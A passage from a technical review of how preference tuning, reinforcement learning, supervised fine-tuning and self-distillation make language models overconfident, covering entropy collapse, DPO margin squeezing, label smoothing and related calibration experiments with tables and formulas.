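However, answers can improve without entropy collapse. In another run, the researchers added a bonus for entropy whenever it fell below its starting level. The model finished with an entropy of 0.31 and an average accuracy of 45.4% on five mathematics benchmarks. Ordinary GRPO raised accuracy from 20.4% to 45.0%.

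Random sampling errors also help concentrate probability. In *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) dispute the sharp line between matching a distribution and seeking reward. They prove that an ideal update with pass-or-fail rewards keeps the proportions among correct responses unchanged, so reinforcement learning can also be understood as matching the model's own distribution with the wrong responses removed. Real updates use a limited number of samples, so a response that happens to come up too often gains probability, and the next round samples from the altered model. Under a condition on the shape of the entropy function, these random errors lower entropy on average even when they favour no particular response, much as a small population loses gene variants by chance. The researchers also ran a version that punished every response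 equally. They observed the rare, sharp falls in entropy that their theory predicts, even though punishing likely responses most often might be expected to spread probability out.

### Changing entropy directly

Jin and colleagues also tested whether entropy collapse and overconfidence occur together. They added a term αH to the GRPO objective, where H is the average entropy per token, and trained the model with α set to −0.001, 0, 0.001 and 0.002. The term rewards high entropy when α is positive and low entropy when it is negative. They compared the average log-probability per token in right and wrong responses.

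Before training, right responses generally had higher probabilities than wrong ones. Ordinary GRPO raised the probabilities of both and narrowed the difference between them. The negative coefficient made both changes larger, while the positive ones made them smaller. The four runs ranked in the same order for overconfidence as for entropy collapse.

The researchers set the coefficient, so the experiment shows that it affects token probabilities. It is weaker evidence that entropy collapse causes overconfidence, and Jin and colleagues claim only a "potential correlation". Part of the result follows from the definition of entropy, which is the average negative log-probability of text that a model samples from its own distribution. A model pushed towards low entropy must therefore assign more probability, on average, to what it writes. The narrowing difference between right and wrong responses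 is more informative, because the definition doesn't require it.

This test also didn't measure calibration in the usual sense. It reported no ECE, and the model wasn't asked how sure it was. The probability of each token in a long solution differs from the probability of the final answer, since many differently worded solutions can end in the same number. A model's wording could therefore become more repetitive without its final answers becoming more probable.

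### How DPO widens the margin

In its standard form, DPO samples no new responses, but the same pressure appears in its loss. For each pair of a chosen and a rejected answer, define the margin as the change in their log-odds since the start of training:

$$\Delta = \log \frac{\pi(y_{\text{chosen}})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{chosen}})} - \log \frac{\pi(y_{\text{rejected}})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{rejected}})}$$

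The loss is −log σ(βΔ), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss's slope with respect to the margin Δ is −βσ(−βΔ). This slope moves toward zero as the margin grows but stays negative at every finite margin, so a wider margin always lowers the loss. Huang and colleagues base their explanation on this in *The Alignment Paradox*, which followed Llama-3.1-8B through the Tülu 3 recipe. They argue that a model that doesn't know the fact in question can still reduce the loss by increasing the lead of one token over the rest.

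That last step doesn't follow from the slope alone. The margin compares two given answers, so it can grow when the rejected answer becomes less likely, even if the chosen one becomes no more likely. In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) found that during DPO the chosen and rejected answers both lost probability, as did every variant of them that they tracked. That probability must have moved to other answers.

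Penalising one token can concentrate probability on the token that is already most likely, which is called the *squeezing effect*. A language model computes a score, called a logit, for each token and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. When training penalises a token, it lowers that token's logit and raises each other logit in proportion to its token's current probability. Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 70%, 20%, 9% and 1%, and training penalises the last. With a step size of 1, the logits change by +0.70, +0.20, +0.09 and −0.99, and the probabilities become about 80%, 14%, 6% and 0.2%. The leading token gains about ten percentage points, almost all of them from the two middle tokens, which training did not penalise.

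Ren and Sutherland checked this on models of 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters, using 5,000 preference pairs. At each position in the chosen answer, they recorded the log-probability of the token the model rated most likely. Over eight passes of DPO through the data, the sum of these log-probabilities rose from −113 to −63, faster than the chosen answer's log-probability had risen during SFT. These tokens need not form a good answer, since DPO was strengthening whichever tokens the model already rated likely.

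Penalising a likely token has the opposite effect. If training pushes down the 70% token in the example with the same step, that token falls to about 60% and the other three gain. This reconciles Jin and colleagues' finding that below-average responses raise entropy in reinforcement learning with the claim in *SPS* (2026) that squeezing causes entropy collapse. When a model learns from its own samples, training mostly penalises likely tokens, which spreads probability out, but it sometimes penalises unlikely ones, which concentrates it. Standard DPO uses answers that people or other models wrote, and these are often unlikely from the start. They also become less likely as training continues, and according to Ren's thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), this makes the squeezing stronger.

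Ren and Sutherland's remedy fits this account. They used SFT on both the chosen and the rejected answers, so that the rejected ones were no longer improbable when DPO began. This weakened the squeezing, and after four passes of DPO, ChatGPT preferred the resulting model's answers to those of the ordinary pipeline in 69% of comparisons. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reduces squeezing by changing the optimiser instead. Neither study tested calibration; Ren and Sutherland measured the probability of chat responses but didn't score whether they were correct.

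### A trial of bounded margins

If ever-wider margins cause near-certain errors, limiting the margin should reduce those errors. Huang and colleagues cap βΔ in the DPO loss, so widening a pair's margin beyond the cap no longer lowers the loss. The cap is 3.8 when the original model is certain and lower when its distribution is more spread out, so the model has less room to become confident where it began unsure.

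They trained Mistral-7B for ten epochs (passes through the preference data) with each version of DPO and counted the wrong answers the model gave with near certainty on the same factual questions as before.

| Epoch | Near-certain errors, standard → bounded | Reduction | Accuracy, standard → bounded | ECE, standard → bounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,630 → 1,591 | 2.4% | 47.6% → 47.6% | 28.2 → 27.9 points |
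| 3 | 1,890 → 1,612 | 14.7% | 46.8% → 47.5% | 32.4 → 29.1 points |
| 8 | 2,409 → 1,559 | 35.3% | 43.8% → 47.6% | 39.1 → 33.2 points |
| 10 | 2,137 → 1,480 | 30.7% | 42.9% → 47.6% | 41.0 → 36.3 points |

The reduction of 35.3% comes from the eighth epoch, where the difference was largest. At that point, about 19% of the standard model's errors were made with near-certainty, compared with 13% of the bounded model's, so a drop in the number of errors does not fully explain the reduction. Because the two runs differed only in the ceiling, the trial is better evidence of a cause than comparisons of released models.

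It also shows that the ceiling has little effect in ordinary use. After one epoch, few margins had reached it, and it removed only 39 of 1,630 near-certain errors. The bounded model's ECE continued to rise while its accuracy stayed the same, which suggests that its confidence was still growing below the 0.95 threshold. With standard DPO, near-certain errors fell between the eighth and tenth epochs even though the top token's lead continued to widen, so a wider lead doesn't always bring more of these errors. Qwen3-8B showed no runaway growth in that lead under standard DPO, and bounding its margins made no appreciable difference. Unbounded margins can therefore account for part of the rise in some models trained on the same preferences for a long time, but most of Mistral's near-certain errors were already present after one epoch.

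### Preference collapse and its repair

The DPO loss pushes the margin towards infinity only if each pair has one fixed label. When raters disagree about the same pair, the optimal margin is finite but can still be extreme. If 60% of raters prefer A to B, the expected loss is lowest where σ(βΔ) equals 0.6, so βΔ is about 0.41. With β at 0.1, Δ is about 4.1, which multiplies the odds of A by 58. A model that gave A and B equal probability before training would then choose A over B 98% of the time, although only 60% of raters preferred it.

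Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, define *preference collapse* as a model favouring the preferred answer by more than people do. They argue that this carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter whether or not it is correct. They tested four models that had been through RLHF (preference tuning by reinforcement learning) or DPO, measuring confidence as the rescaled probability of the letters A to D. They chose these models for their poor calibration and left out the official Llama-3.1-8B partly because it was already reasonably calibrated, so their starting figures don't represent preference-tuned models in general.

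The paper's fix, *calibration-aware fine-tuning*, is a short round of SFT on 3,000 multiple-choice questions, with the correct letter as the target. The table gives ECE in percentage points on 2,000 other questions from the same three datasets. Temperature scaling, the standard comparison, divides all the model's logits by one constant without changing its weights.

| Model | ECE after preference tuning | With temperature scaling | After calibration-aware fine-tuning | Accuracy, before → after fine-tuning |
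|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 19.5 | 11.3 | 2.4 | 62.3% → 64.1% |
| Vicuna-7B | 14.2 | 6.0 | 3.8 | 43.4% → 44.8% |
| Olmo 2-7B | 15.6 | 6.7 | 5.4 | 62.1% → 66.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 20.1 | 8.0 | 6.5 | 63.3% → 65.1% |

Calibration also improved on ARC-Challenge, a science benchmark the researchers kept out of training, although temperature scaling did slightly better there for two of the four models. On familiar datasets, a single constant removes around half the error, which suggests that much of the damage is a fairly uniform sharpening, as expected under the reward account. A constant can't undo all of it, because the exponential tilt depends on the reward differences for each question.

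Xiao and colleagues explain the success of the repair with a theory of two regimes. The threshold between them is the highest accuracy a model could have with an ECE of zero. A model below the threshold is in the *calibratable* regime and can become perfectly calibrated without losing accuracy, while a model above it must keep some calibration error. They place preference-tuned models in the calibratable regime, where adding a penalty for miscalibration made little difference. When they also trained on the text of the questions, the Tulu model's accuracy rose to 83% on the familiar datasets, but its ECE was 9.0 points even with the penalty.

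The threshold is less well supported than the results. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows where it lies for a given model. High accuracy alone can't rule out an ECE of zero, since a model could give each of its answers a probability equal to its overall accuracy. The repair also doesn't prove that preference collapse caused the overconfidence, since training on multiple-choice questions might correct overconfidence from any source.

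### From answer probability to a stated "95%"

Almost all of this evidence concerns the probabilities that a model assigns to its answers or tokens. The more familiar complaint is that a model writes "95%" when it should write "60%". Zhang and colleagues found that the confidence a model states is only loosely related to its answer probability.

The difficulty follows from the theory itself, because a stated percentage is also text and the formula for the optimum applies to it. Suppose a model could reply "B, 70%" or "B, 95%". Ordinary RLVR rewards both replies equally, so the formula multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, exp(reward/β), and the ratio between them does not change. For any given answer, ideal reward training therefore leaves the distribution of stated confidence unchanged, even if it makes the model nearly certain to give that answer.

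The account needs a further step to explain why stated confidence rises. One possibility is that high percentages accompany right answers somewhat more often than wrong ones, so training that rewards right answers also reinforces high percentages. The model may then state high percentages even on questions where its accuracy hasn't improved. Alternatively, if a reward model gives confident wording higher scores, training pushes stated confidence up directly. Random drift could also concentrate the percentages on a few values, though not necessarily high ones.

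*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that the models it studied concentrated probability on very few confidence values, and that this persisted through training even with a reward for calibration. Expected calibration error (ECE) improved, but mainly because the models shifted probability among those few values, without learning to tell right answers from wrong ones. Training has little opportunity to reward a value that the model rarely generates. This helps explain why a model that usually writes "95%" continues to do so, but not why it started.

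Optimising for reward can also produce well-calibrated percentages. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-4B to write the probability, from 1% to 99%, that disabling a given gene would strongly affect a cell. The reward was a proper scoring rule, the logarithm of the probability the model had given to the actual result. With PPO and with RLOO, a related algorithm, the ECE on new genes was at most 4 points. The model was still learning to choose the best-scoring output, but under this reward the best-scoring number was the true probability. This fits the view in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) that calibration "does not emerge from a correctness reward" and needs training of its own.

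GRPO, with the same model, data and reward, had an ECE of 29 points and nearly the same accuracy. In a simpler simulation with known probabilities, it gave 99% to events with a chance above one half and 1% to those below. Bereket and Leskovec traced this to one step in the algorithm, which divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation. When most of the model's predictions are above 50%, their scores vary more if the event doesn't happen than if it does. The division therefore shrinks the penalty for being confidently wrong more than the reward for being confidently right, and the imbalance grows as the predictions become more extreme. When they removed the division, the ECE fell to 3.6 points.

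## The view that hard labels teach certainty

Reward training can't account for the whole rise, because confidence also increases after SFT alone, as it did in Huang and colleagues' multilingual tests. A common explanation is the form of the training targets. SFT uses *hard labels*, which at each position in an example answer put probability 1 on the token the writer chose and 0 on every other token in the vocabulary. Nguyen, He and colleagues (2025), in *Smoothing Out Hallucinations*, give the example of a sentence that begins "The student did well in". If the training text continues with "physics", the loss counts "maths" and "arts" as wrong. They argue that the model therefore learns to disregard reasonable alternatives and becomes overconfident.

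The trouble with this argument is that pretraining uses hard labels too, and base models' answer probabilities are often well calibrated.

### What the loss rewards

Suppose that 100 training questions look alike to the model, and that the label is A for 70 of them and B for the other 30. The model has to give A the same probability q every time. Its average loss is

$$L(q) = -0.7 \log q - 0.3 \log(1-q)$$

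Suppose a question appears 100 times in the training data, labelled A 70 times and B 30 times, and the model gives A a probability of q. Each example labelled A pushes the logit of A up in proportion to 1−q, and each example labelled B pushes it down in proportion to q. These pushes balance when 70(1−q) equals 30q, which happens at q = 0.7. The loss is therefore lowest when the model's probability matches the proportion of A labels, even though each label is certain. The average loss is about 0.61 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) at q = 0.7, 0.76 at q = 0.9 and 1.39 at q = 0.99.

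Hard labels therefore penalise overconfidence as long as the model cannot tell the questions apart. They can also leave a model well calibrated in practice. Xie and colleagues report an ECE of 3.4 points after SFT on the model's own answers.

### Memorising the examples

A large network can usually tell the questions apart by their wording, and after enough passes it can link each one to its label. The 30 questions labelled B then no longer lower the probability it gives A on the 70 labelled A. For a single memorised example, the loss is −log q, where q is the probability the model gives the example's label. The loss keeps falling until q reaches 1, which is impossible with finite logits, so every further pass pushes q a little higher.

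This certainty is justified on the training questions, since the model now gets them all right. But if it also assigns 99% probability to its answers on new questions, and only 70% of them are right, its test loss is about 1.39 nats, more than twice the 0.61 of a model that assigns them 70%. Fine-tuning can therefore raise test loss without changing accuracy.

In *The Hyperfitting Phenomenon*, Carlsson, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained several models for 20 epochs on 2,000 passages of fiction, until the training loss was close to zero, and then tested them on other text. The average probability that Llama-3.1-8B gave its most likely token on the unseen text rose from 48.4% to 74.4%. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, rose from 13.1 to 103, so the loss rose from about 2.6 to 4.6 nats. In one test passage the model gave "United" a 92.8% probability after "Manchester",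 although the text continued with "City" and neither "Manchester" nor "United" appeared in the training passages. The tendency to put nearly all the probability on one token had carried over to new text. Which token received it depended partly on chance, since training on the same passages in a different order produced noticeably different predictions.

The same training improved the model's writing. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely token, people judged 25.6% of its longer continuations at least as good as the original text before hyperfitting, and 42.9% after. A developer who looks only at output quality may therefore have good reason to keep training after the probabilities have stopped being informative. *Beyond Temperature* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2026) found that sharpening the original model to the same entropy did not reproduce the gain in diversity, because hyperfitting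 also changes the order in which the model ranks tokens. Temperature scaling doesn't change that order, so it can't fully undo the effect of hyperfitting.

Twenty epochs is far more than usual. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, describe one to five as typical. Even in that range, one epoch can change how well a model's confidence separates good outputs from bad ones. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) measured this separation after each of ten epochs of training on translation, question answering and mathematics. On a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect, the score dropped by as much as 0.29 from one epoch to the next. But SFT improved the score almost as often as it made it worse, so the damage does not simply build up with training.

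### Answers without hedges and facts the model lacks

SFT trains a model to reproduce the wording of its example answers, including any hedges. If those answers never contain "I think" or "I'm not sure", the model learns to leave such phrases out, however uncertain the answer is. It can assign 70% probability to A and still write "The answer is A" every time.

Several researchers suspected that the harm would be greatest when the examples contain facts the model doesn't know, because it would learn to assert things without basis. Two studies from 2024 tested this. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) asked PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, each question many times with ten sets of worked examples. They classed a fact as unknown if the model never got it right. Then they fine-tuned the model on an even mix of known and unknown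 facts.

The model fitted the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its accuracy on new questions peaked at 43.0% within about ten epochs, when it had fitted most of the known facts and few of the unknown ones. After 50 epochs it had memorised all the training facts, and accuracy had fallen to 38.8%. Training on unknown facts alone did more damage. On questions that the base model had reliably answered correctly, accuracy fell from 95.6% at the best stopping point to 55.8% after 50 epochs.

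Gekhman and colleagues also replaced the unknown answers in the mixed data with "I don't know". The model was then right on 61.8% of the questions it answered, and this figure didn't fall with longer training. However, it answered only 59% of the questions at the early stopping point and 56% at the end. It got about 36% and 34% of all questions right, fewer than without the relabelling, so it declined some questions that it could have answered correctly.

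Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, explain what a model can learn from an example whose answer it doesn't know. The model can't link the question to the answer, but it can still lower its loss by learning what answers to unfamiliar questions generally look like. The researchers trained Llama 2 7B on trivia questions in three ways. When they labelled every example with the true answer, the model gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. When they labelled the unfamiliar examples "I don't know", it increasingly gave that reply instead. When they assigned the same number of "I don't know" labels at random, the model used the phrase equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions. Evidently, a model can learn to say "I don't know" when a question is unfamiliar, but only if the training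 labels match what is unfamiliar to it.

Their multiple-choice experiment had a different result for answer probability. When the correct answers to the unfamiliar training examples were evenly spread over A to D, the model's probabilities on unfamiliar test questions moved towards 25% each, and when they were half B and half C, the probabilities moved towards 50% for each of those letters. As with the 100 similar questions, the probabilities moved towards the answer frequencies in training, which produces suitably low confidence. Training on unknown facts can therefore teach a model to assert an answer without raising the probability it assigns to that answer.

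That may change once the model has memorised the new facts. According to Dang and colleagues, Sun and others found in 2025 that learning a new fact makes the tokens of its answer much more probable even in unrelated contexts. Dang and colleagues used invented biographies in their own experiments to control which facts a small Qwen model had seen before fine-tuning. They replaced all the training facts of one type, such as what people had studied, with unknown ones. After three epochs, the model's accuracy on the facts of that type it had already known was less than half what it was after training on known facts only. Keeping some known facts of that type in the data limited the harm, and adding a few near the end of training repaired much of it.

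Neither Gekhman and colleagues nor Dang and colleagues measured confidence. Their results are relevant to overconfidence because a large fall in accuracy widens the gap between confidence and accuracy unless confidence falls by as much.

### Examples the model already gets right

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion in *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, that familiar examples cause overconfidence and unfamiliar ones improve calibration. They sorted questions by a method based on Gekhman and colleagues' and built six training sets of equal size, ranging from entirely unknown to entirely known. On OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, Llama3-8B's expected calibration error rose as the share of known examples grew, while accuracy showed no regular trend.

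The training curves show that during training on known examples, test accuracy stopped improving after about 200 steps, but confidence kept rising. By the end, the model's average confidence was above 85% for both right and wrong answers. When the model trained on unknown examples, accuracy and confidence rose together, and confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better (AUROC 0.85, against 0.77 with known examples). The researchers saw the same pattern in three other models, and with full fine-tuning as well as LoRA, which saves computing resources by training only a small set of added weights.

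The conflict with the 2024 studies is smaller than it seems, because Wang and colleagues measured answer probability, not whether the model asserts things it doesn't know. Their result agrees with that of Kang and colleagues, who found spread-out probabilities on unfamiliar multiple-choice questions. The choice of examples probably also explains part of the conflict. A set of known questions contains only questions the model already gets right, so a probability near 100% is correct for that set, and the loss moves the model towards it even without memorisation. The test set also includes questions the model gets wrong, so the same probability is too high there.

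Ordinary training data contain both examples the model already knows and examples it doesn't. Deleting a quarter of the known ones improved calibration on ARC-Challenge but worsened it on OpenBookQA. Wang and colleagues' remedy, *CogCalib*, keeps all the data and treats an example as known if the model's current loss on it is below a threshold that changes during training. It adds a penalty on concentrated probability to the loss for known examples and uses the ordinary loss for the rest. A low loss can also mean that the model has just memorised the example, so the penalty should restrain memorisation too.

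The table shows results for Llama3-8B with label smoothing (described below) as the penalty. Winogrande tests common sense through ambiguous pronouns, and BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions. ECE is in percentage points.

| Dataset | ECE after ordinary SFT | With temperature scaling | With CogCalib | Accuracy, SFT → CogCalib |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 11.2 | 9.9 | 2.5 | 84.8% → 85.6% |
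| ARC-Challenge | 16.5 | 12.3 | 4.8 | 81.4% → 81.6% |
| Winogrande, small | 20.5 | 15.4 | 8.9 | 78.0% → 80.1% |
| Winogrande, medium | 14.8 | 11.5 | 4.1 | 84.5% → 84.5% |
| BoolQ | 9.5 | 7.7 | 2.0 | 90.1% → 90.2% |

Applying the penalty to every example, or to a random selection of the same size, lowered accuracy in the researchers' comparisons, so the distinction between known and unknown examples seems to matter, not just the amount of smoothing. Transfer to other subjects was weaker. After training on OpenBookQA, the ECE on psychology questions fell from 23.4 points to 14.8. All the models had already been instruction-tuned, so these experiments show what further SFT does to a tuned model, not what turned the base model into an overconfident one.

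### Training confidence on high targets only

Selecting examples that the model gets right can also spoil training meant to improve stated confidence. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) studied the tuned version of Gemma 3 4B, which stated near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of trivia questions and was right on 57.2%. To teach the model to state percentages based on its own consistency, Cacioli sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 questions and turned the number of correct ones into a target, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. Cacioli publicly registered the method and the conditions for stopping before the experiment.

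As planned, Cacioli kept only the questions whose most common answer was correct, to avoid training the model on wrong answers. This removed most of the low targets and left 1,107 questions, nearly all with a target of 95%. Fine-tuning on them lowered the AUROC of stated confidence from 0.554 to 0.509, slightly raised the share of answers with near-maximum confidence, to 98.4%, and reduced accuracy by 7.6 points. Under the preregistered rule, the project should have stopped after these results.

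The failure follows from the loss, because when almost every example has the target "95%", the model can fit the data by writing "95%" whatever the question. Cacioli removed the filter and repeated the training with all 2,000 questions, including 729 that the model had got wrong ten times out of ten. AUROC rose to 0.774. In a control run with the same targets shuffled among the questions, it was 0.501, so learning the format of the replies was not enough to produce the gain. In the control, the model also memorised the labels easily, since after only three epochs the training loss was as low with the shuffled targets as with the real ones.

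The rescued model could rank its answers but was still badly calibrated. It wrote "5%" or "95%" almost every time, and was right on 22.3% of the first group and 77.1% of the second. Its mean confidence was close to its overall accuracy because the errors cancelled, but its ECE, calculated from these groups, was about 18 points. This is probably partly because the program always picked the most likely token. If a model gives "95%" a probability of 0.77 and "5%" a probability of 0.23, its output distribution still reflects its uncertainty, but the program picks "95%" every time. Cacioli had not planned the second run in advance, and it used one model and one random seed, so it is weaker evidence than the failure that prompted it.

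### Label smoothing as a test

If hard labels contribute to overconfidence, softer ones should reduce it. *Label smoothing* takes a small share β of the target probability and divides it equally among all K possible outputs:

$$L = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} \left[(1-\beta)\, y_k + \frac{\beta}{K}\right] \log p_k$$

Here y is the hard label, 1 for the given answer and 0 for the rest, and p is the model's distribution. With four options and β at 0.1, the target is 92.5% for the given answer and 2.5% for each of the other three. The model's probability for a memorised answer now stops rising at 92.5% instead of moving towards 100%. But smoothing can also make a calibrated model slightly underconfident. In the example of the 100 questions, extended to four options, the best probability for A falls from 70% to 65.5%.

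In *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025) fine-tuned three base models on each of three public instruction datasets, without label smoothing (β = 0) and with it (β = 0.1). The table gives the ECE of answer probability on MMLU for each setting, in percentage points.

| Model | Alpaca | Tülu 3 | OpenHermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 13.4 → 9.4 | 9.6 → 2.8 | 7.1 → 1.4 |
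| Llama-3-8B | 11.3 → 7.3 | 5.0 → 1.2 | 3.8 → 1.6 |
| Gemma2-2B | 34.3 → 12.5 | 34.1 → 2.0 | 35.3 → 1.6 |

ECE fell in every case, and accuracy changed by at most 1.1 points. In the multilingual follow-up, ordinary SFT on OpenHermes raised Gemma's ECE on GlobalMMLU steeply, but SFT with smoothing left it at 4.4 points, slightly below the base model's. Smoothing helped much less on MMLU-ProX, where it lowered Llama's ECE after training on the same data only from 15.9 to 15.3 points.

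Smoothing must produce this improvement mainly on questions that the model hasn't fitted exactly. In a language model, K is the size of the whole vocabulary, about 256,000 tokens for Gemma2-2B, so the target is about 0.9 for the correct letter and about 0.0000004 for each of the others. A model that matched those targets exactly would still give the correct letter almost 100% once a researcher rescaled the four letters' probabilities to sum to 1. Huang, Lu and Zeng prove that smoothing acts roughly like a penalty on the average distance between the highest logit and the others. With these targets, the loss is lowest when the correct letter's logit is about 14.6 above the others, whereas with a hard label a larger lead always lowers the loss.

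The data and starting model were the same within each comparison, so the experiment shows that softer targets can prevent much of the excess confidence that SFT otherwise produces. As with the repair of preference-tuned models, the remedy's success doesn't show what caused the excess. Huang, Lu and Zeng offer a cause other than hard labels, arguing that fine-tuning makes the model's internal features less diverse, which raises the limit on its calibration error for unfamiliar data. Their tests covered only answer probability, so they don't show whether smoothing changes the percentages that a model states.

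Smoothing had much less effect on Llama 3 models with 1 or 3 billion parameters than on the 8-billion version. Huang, Lu and Zeng attribute this to the last layer, which turns a list of D internal numbers into one logit for each token. The largest possible logits grow with the square root of D. A small model with a large vocabulary is therefore less able to raise one token's logit far above all the others, and its entropy can't fall below a minimum that rises with the size of the vocabulary. If the model can't become very overconfident, smoothing has little to correct and may only make it underconfident.

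Gemma2-2B doesn't fit this pattern, since it is small, has a very large vocabulary and gained the most from smoothing. Huang, Lu and Zeng attribute its gain partly to *softcapping*, a step in Gemma 2 that compresses large logits, which they say makes concentrated predictions easier. That is hard to accept as it stands, because limiting the logits should by itself make such predictions harder. They compared Gemma2-2B with the earlier Gemma-2B, which gained little, but the two models differ in other ways too.

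A developer can take the probabilities for soft labels from a larger model, which gives more to "maths" than to an irrelevant word, instead of spreading probability evenly over the vocabulary. Nguyen and colleagues did this by adding a term to the SFT loss that moves the student's token probabilities towards a teacher's, then tested the students on summarising news articles. With the strongest weight on the teacher, the share of Llama-2-7B's one-sentence summaries that a checking model judged consistent with the article rose from 73.8% to 76.2%. A second measure of faithfulness fell from 91.2% to 89.7%, and the gains for newer Llama and Qwen models were similarly small. The researchers didn't measure calibration in these trials, so the results don't test their claim that hard labels cause overconfidence. The improvement may also have come from the knowledge contained in the teacher's probabilities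 rather than from the softer labels.

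## The view that students copy a better-informed teacher's certainty

A teacher's probabilities suit a student only if the student has the same information. In *on-policy self-distillation*, a family of methods that spread in 2026, one model acts as both student and teacher. The student gets only the question, while the teacher also gets the solution or some other help, which researchers call *privileged information*. Training moves the student's token probabilities towards the teacher's, so the student may learn a certainty that only the solution justified.

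The current methods date from early 2026, so they can't have raised the stated confidence of Llama-3.1 and other models released before then. But the argument also applies to ordinary SFT. If the people who wrote the example answers looked up the facts, the model learns to imitate answers based on information it doesn't have.

### How a model teaches itself

Robert and Qader (2026) review these methods in *One Symptom, Three Levers* and describe the procedure. The student first writes a complete response to the question. The program then runs the same model, now acting as the teacher, over that response with the solution in the prompt. At each position, the teacher computes the probability of every possible next token given the solution and the student's text so far, without generating any text of its own.

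The loss is the distance between the teacher's and student's distributions, averaged over all positions. If that distance is the forward KL divergence, an update changes each token's logit in proportion to the teacher's probability minus the student's. For example, if the student gives "wait" a probability of 20% and the teacher gives it 2%, the update lowers the logit of "wait". This loss trains only the student. Some versions keep the teacher at the original weights, while others make its weights a slow moving average of the student's.

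The direction of the divergence affects how widely the student spreads its probability. The forward KL is large when the student gives little probability to something the teacher rates as likely, so the student has to cover all the teacher's options. The reverse KL is large when the student gives probability to something the teacher rates as unlikely, so the student can do well by concentrating its probability on one of those options.

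In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Zhang and colleagues studied two methods, both using the reverse KL. SDFT adds an example answer from the dataset to the teacher's prompt, while SDPO adds a correct answer that the student has just produced. The prompts asked for a confidence between 0 and 1 at the end of each response, so the student learned to match the teacher on that number too.

### Three propositions

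Zhang and colleagues explain the resulting overconfidence with three propositions. The first is that the question alone doesn't determine the teacher's chance of success. Suppose the student solves a type of question 40% of the time. The model would solve it 90% of the time with a useful hint, which turns up in a third of cases, and 15% of the time with a useless one. The student doesn't get the hint, so it has no basis for choosing between 90% and 15%. Its best estimate is the weighted average, 40%, which is its own success rate.

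In symbols, let R be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, X the question and Z the privileged information. The student's success rate is μ(X) = P(R=1 | X) and the teacher's is μ_T(X,Z) = P(R=1 | X,Z). If Z carries any information about R beyond what X does, then no function g of the question alone equals μ_T, and

$$\min_g \mathbb{E}\left[(\mu_T(X,Z) - g(X))^2\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\text{Var}(\mu_T(X,Z) \mid X)\right] > 0$$

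with the minimum at g(X) = μ(X).

The second proposition is that extra information makes the teacher's responses less varied. Someone with the solution in front of them has fewer plausible next steps to choose from. If A is the reasoning and H the entropy, then

$$H(A \mid X, Z) = H(A \mid X) - I(A; Z \mid X) < H(A \mid X)$$

where I, the mutual information, measures how much Z narrows down A. Zhang and colleagues argue that a student matching this distribution has to become more certain than its own information warrants, and call the result entropy collapse.

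The third proposition concerns selection. Developers don't pick hints at random; they give the teacher correct solutions. In the example, a teacher that only ever got useful hints would have a success rate of 90%, which is 50 points too high as a target for the student. Formally, if the helpful information never lowers the expected success rate and raises it for some questions, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \text{helpful}}\left[\mu_T(X,Z) - \mu(X)\right] > 0$$

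The proof only averages the assumption over all questions, so the proposition is true almost by definition. Unlike in the first proposition, the average target is not the student's own success rate.

### From the propositions to an overconfident student

The second proposition describes the teacher, and whether the student's entropy also falls depends on the divergence. Return to the questions that look alike to the model, where A is right for 60% and B for 40%. Suppose that the teacher, with the solution in its prompt, gives 99% to whichever answer is right. Under the forward KL, the student's best distribution is the ordinary average of the teacher's, which gives A about 60%, so the student ends up calibrated. Under the reverse KL, the best distribution is proportional to a geometric average:

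$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \left(\frac{0.99}{0.01}\right)^{0.6 - 0.4} \approx 2.5$$

This gives A a probability of about 71%. If the teacher assigns 99.99% probability to the right answer, A gets about 86%. A nearly certain teacher therefore does sharpen the student under the reverse KL. Both methods that Zhang and colleagues tested use the reverse KL.

Experiments further complicate the link to entropy. Robert and Qader cite a test on Qwen3-8B in which self-distillation raised the success rate of single attempts from 71.9% to 73.4% but lowered the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts from 83.6% to 78.5%. The model was producing fewer distinct solutions, yet its token entropy was higher than that of the same model trained with GRPO. In another study they cite, entropy rose when the teacher's prompt contained the criteria for a good answer instead of a solution.

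To apply to stated confidence, the third proposition also needs the extra assumption that the teacher gives a high confidence figure whatever the student wrote. The teacher has both the solution and the student's answer in its context when it gives that figure. If it compared them, it would give low figures to wrong answers and high figures to right ones, and these would average out to the student's accuracy, with no upward bias.

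The teacher may state high confidence just because it is repeating a number from its prompt. In the SDFT prompt that Zhang and colleagues print, the model answer shown to the teacher ends with "Confidence: 1.0". The experiments don't separate this effect from the effect of knowing the solution.

### Eight comparisons

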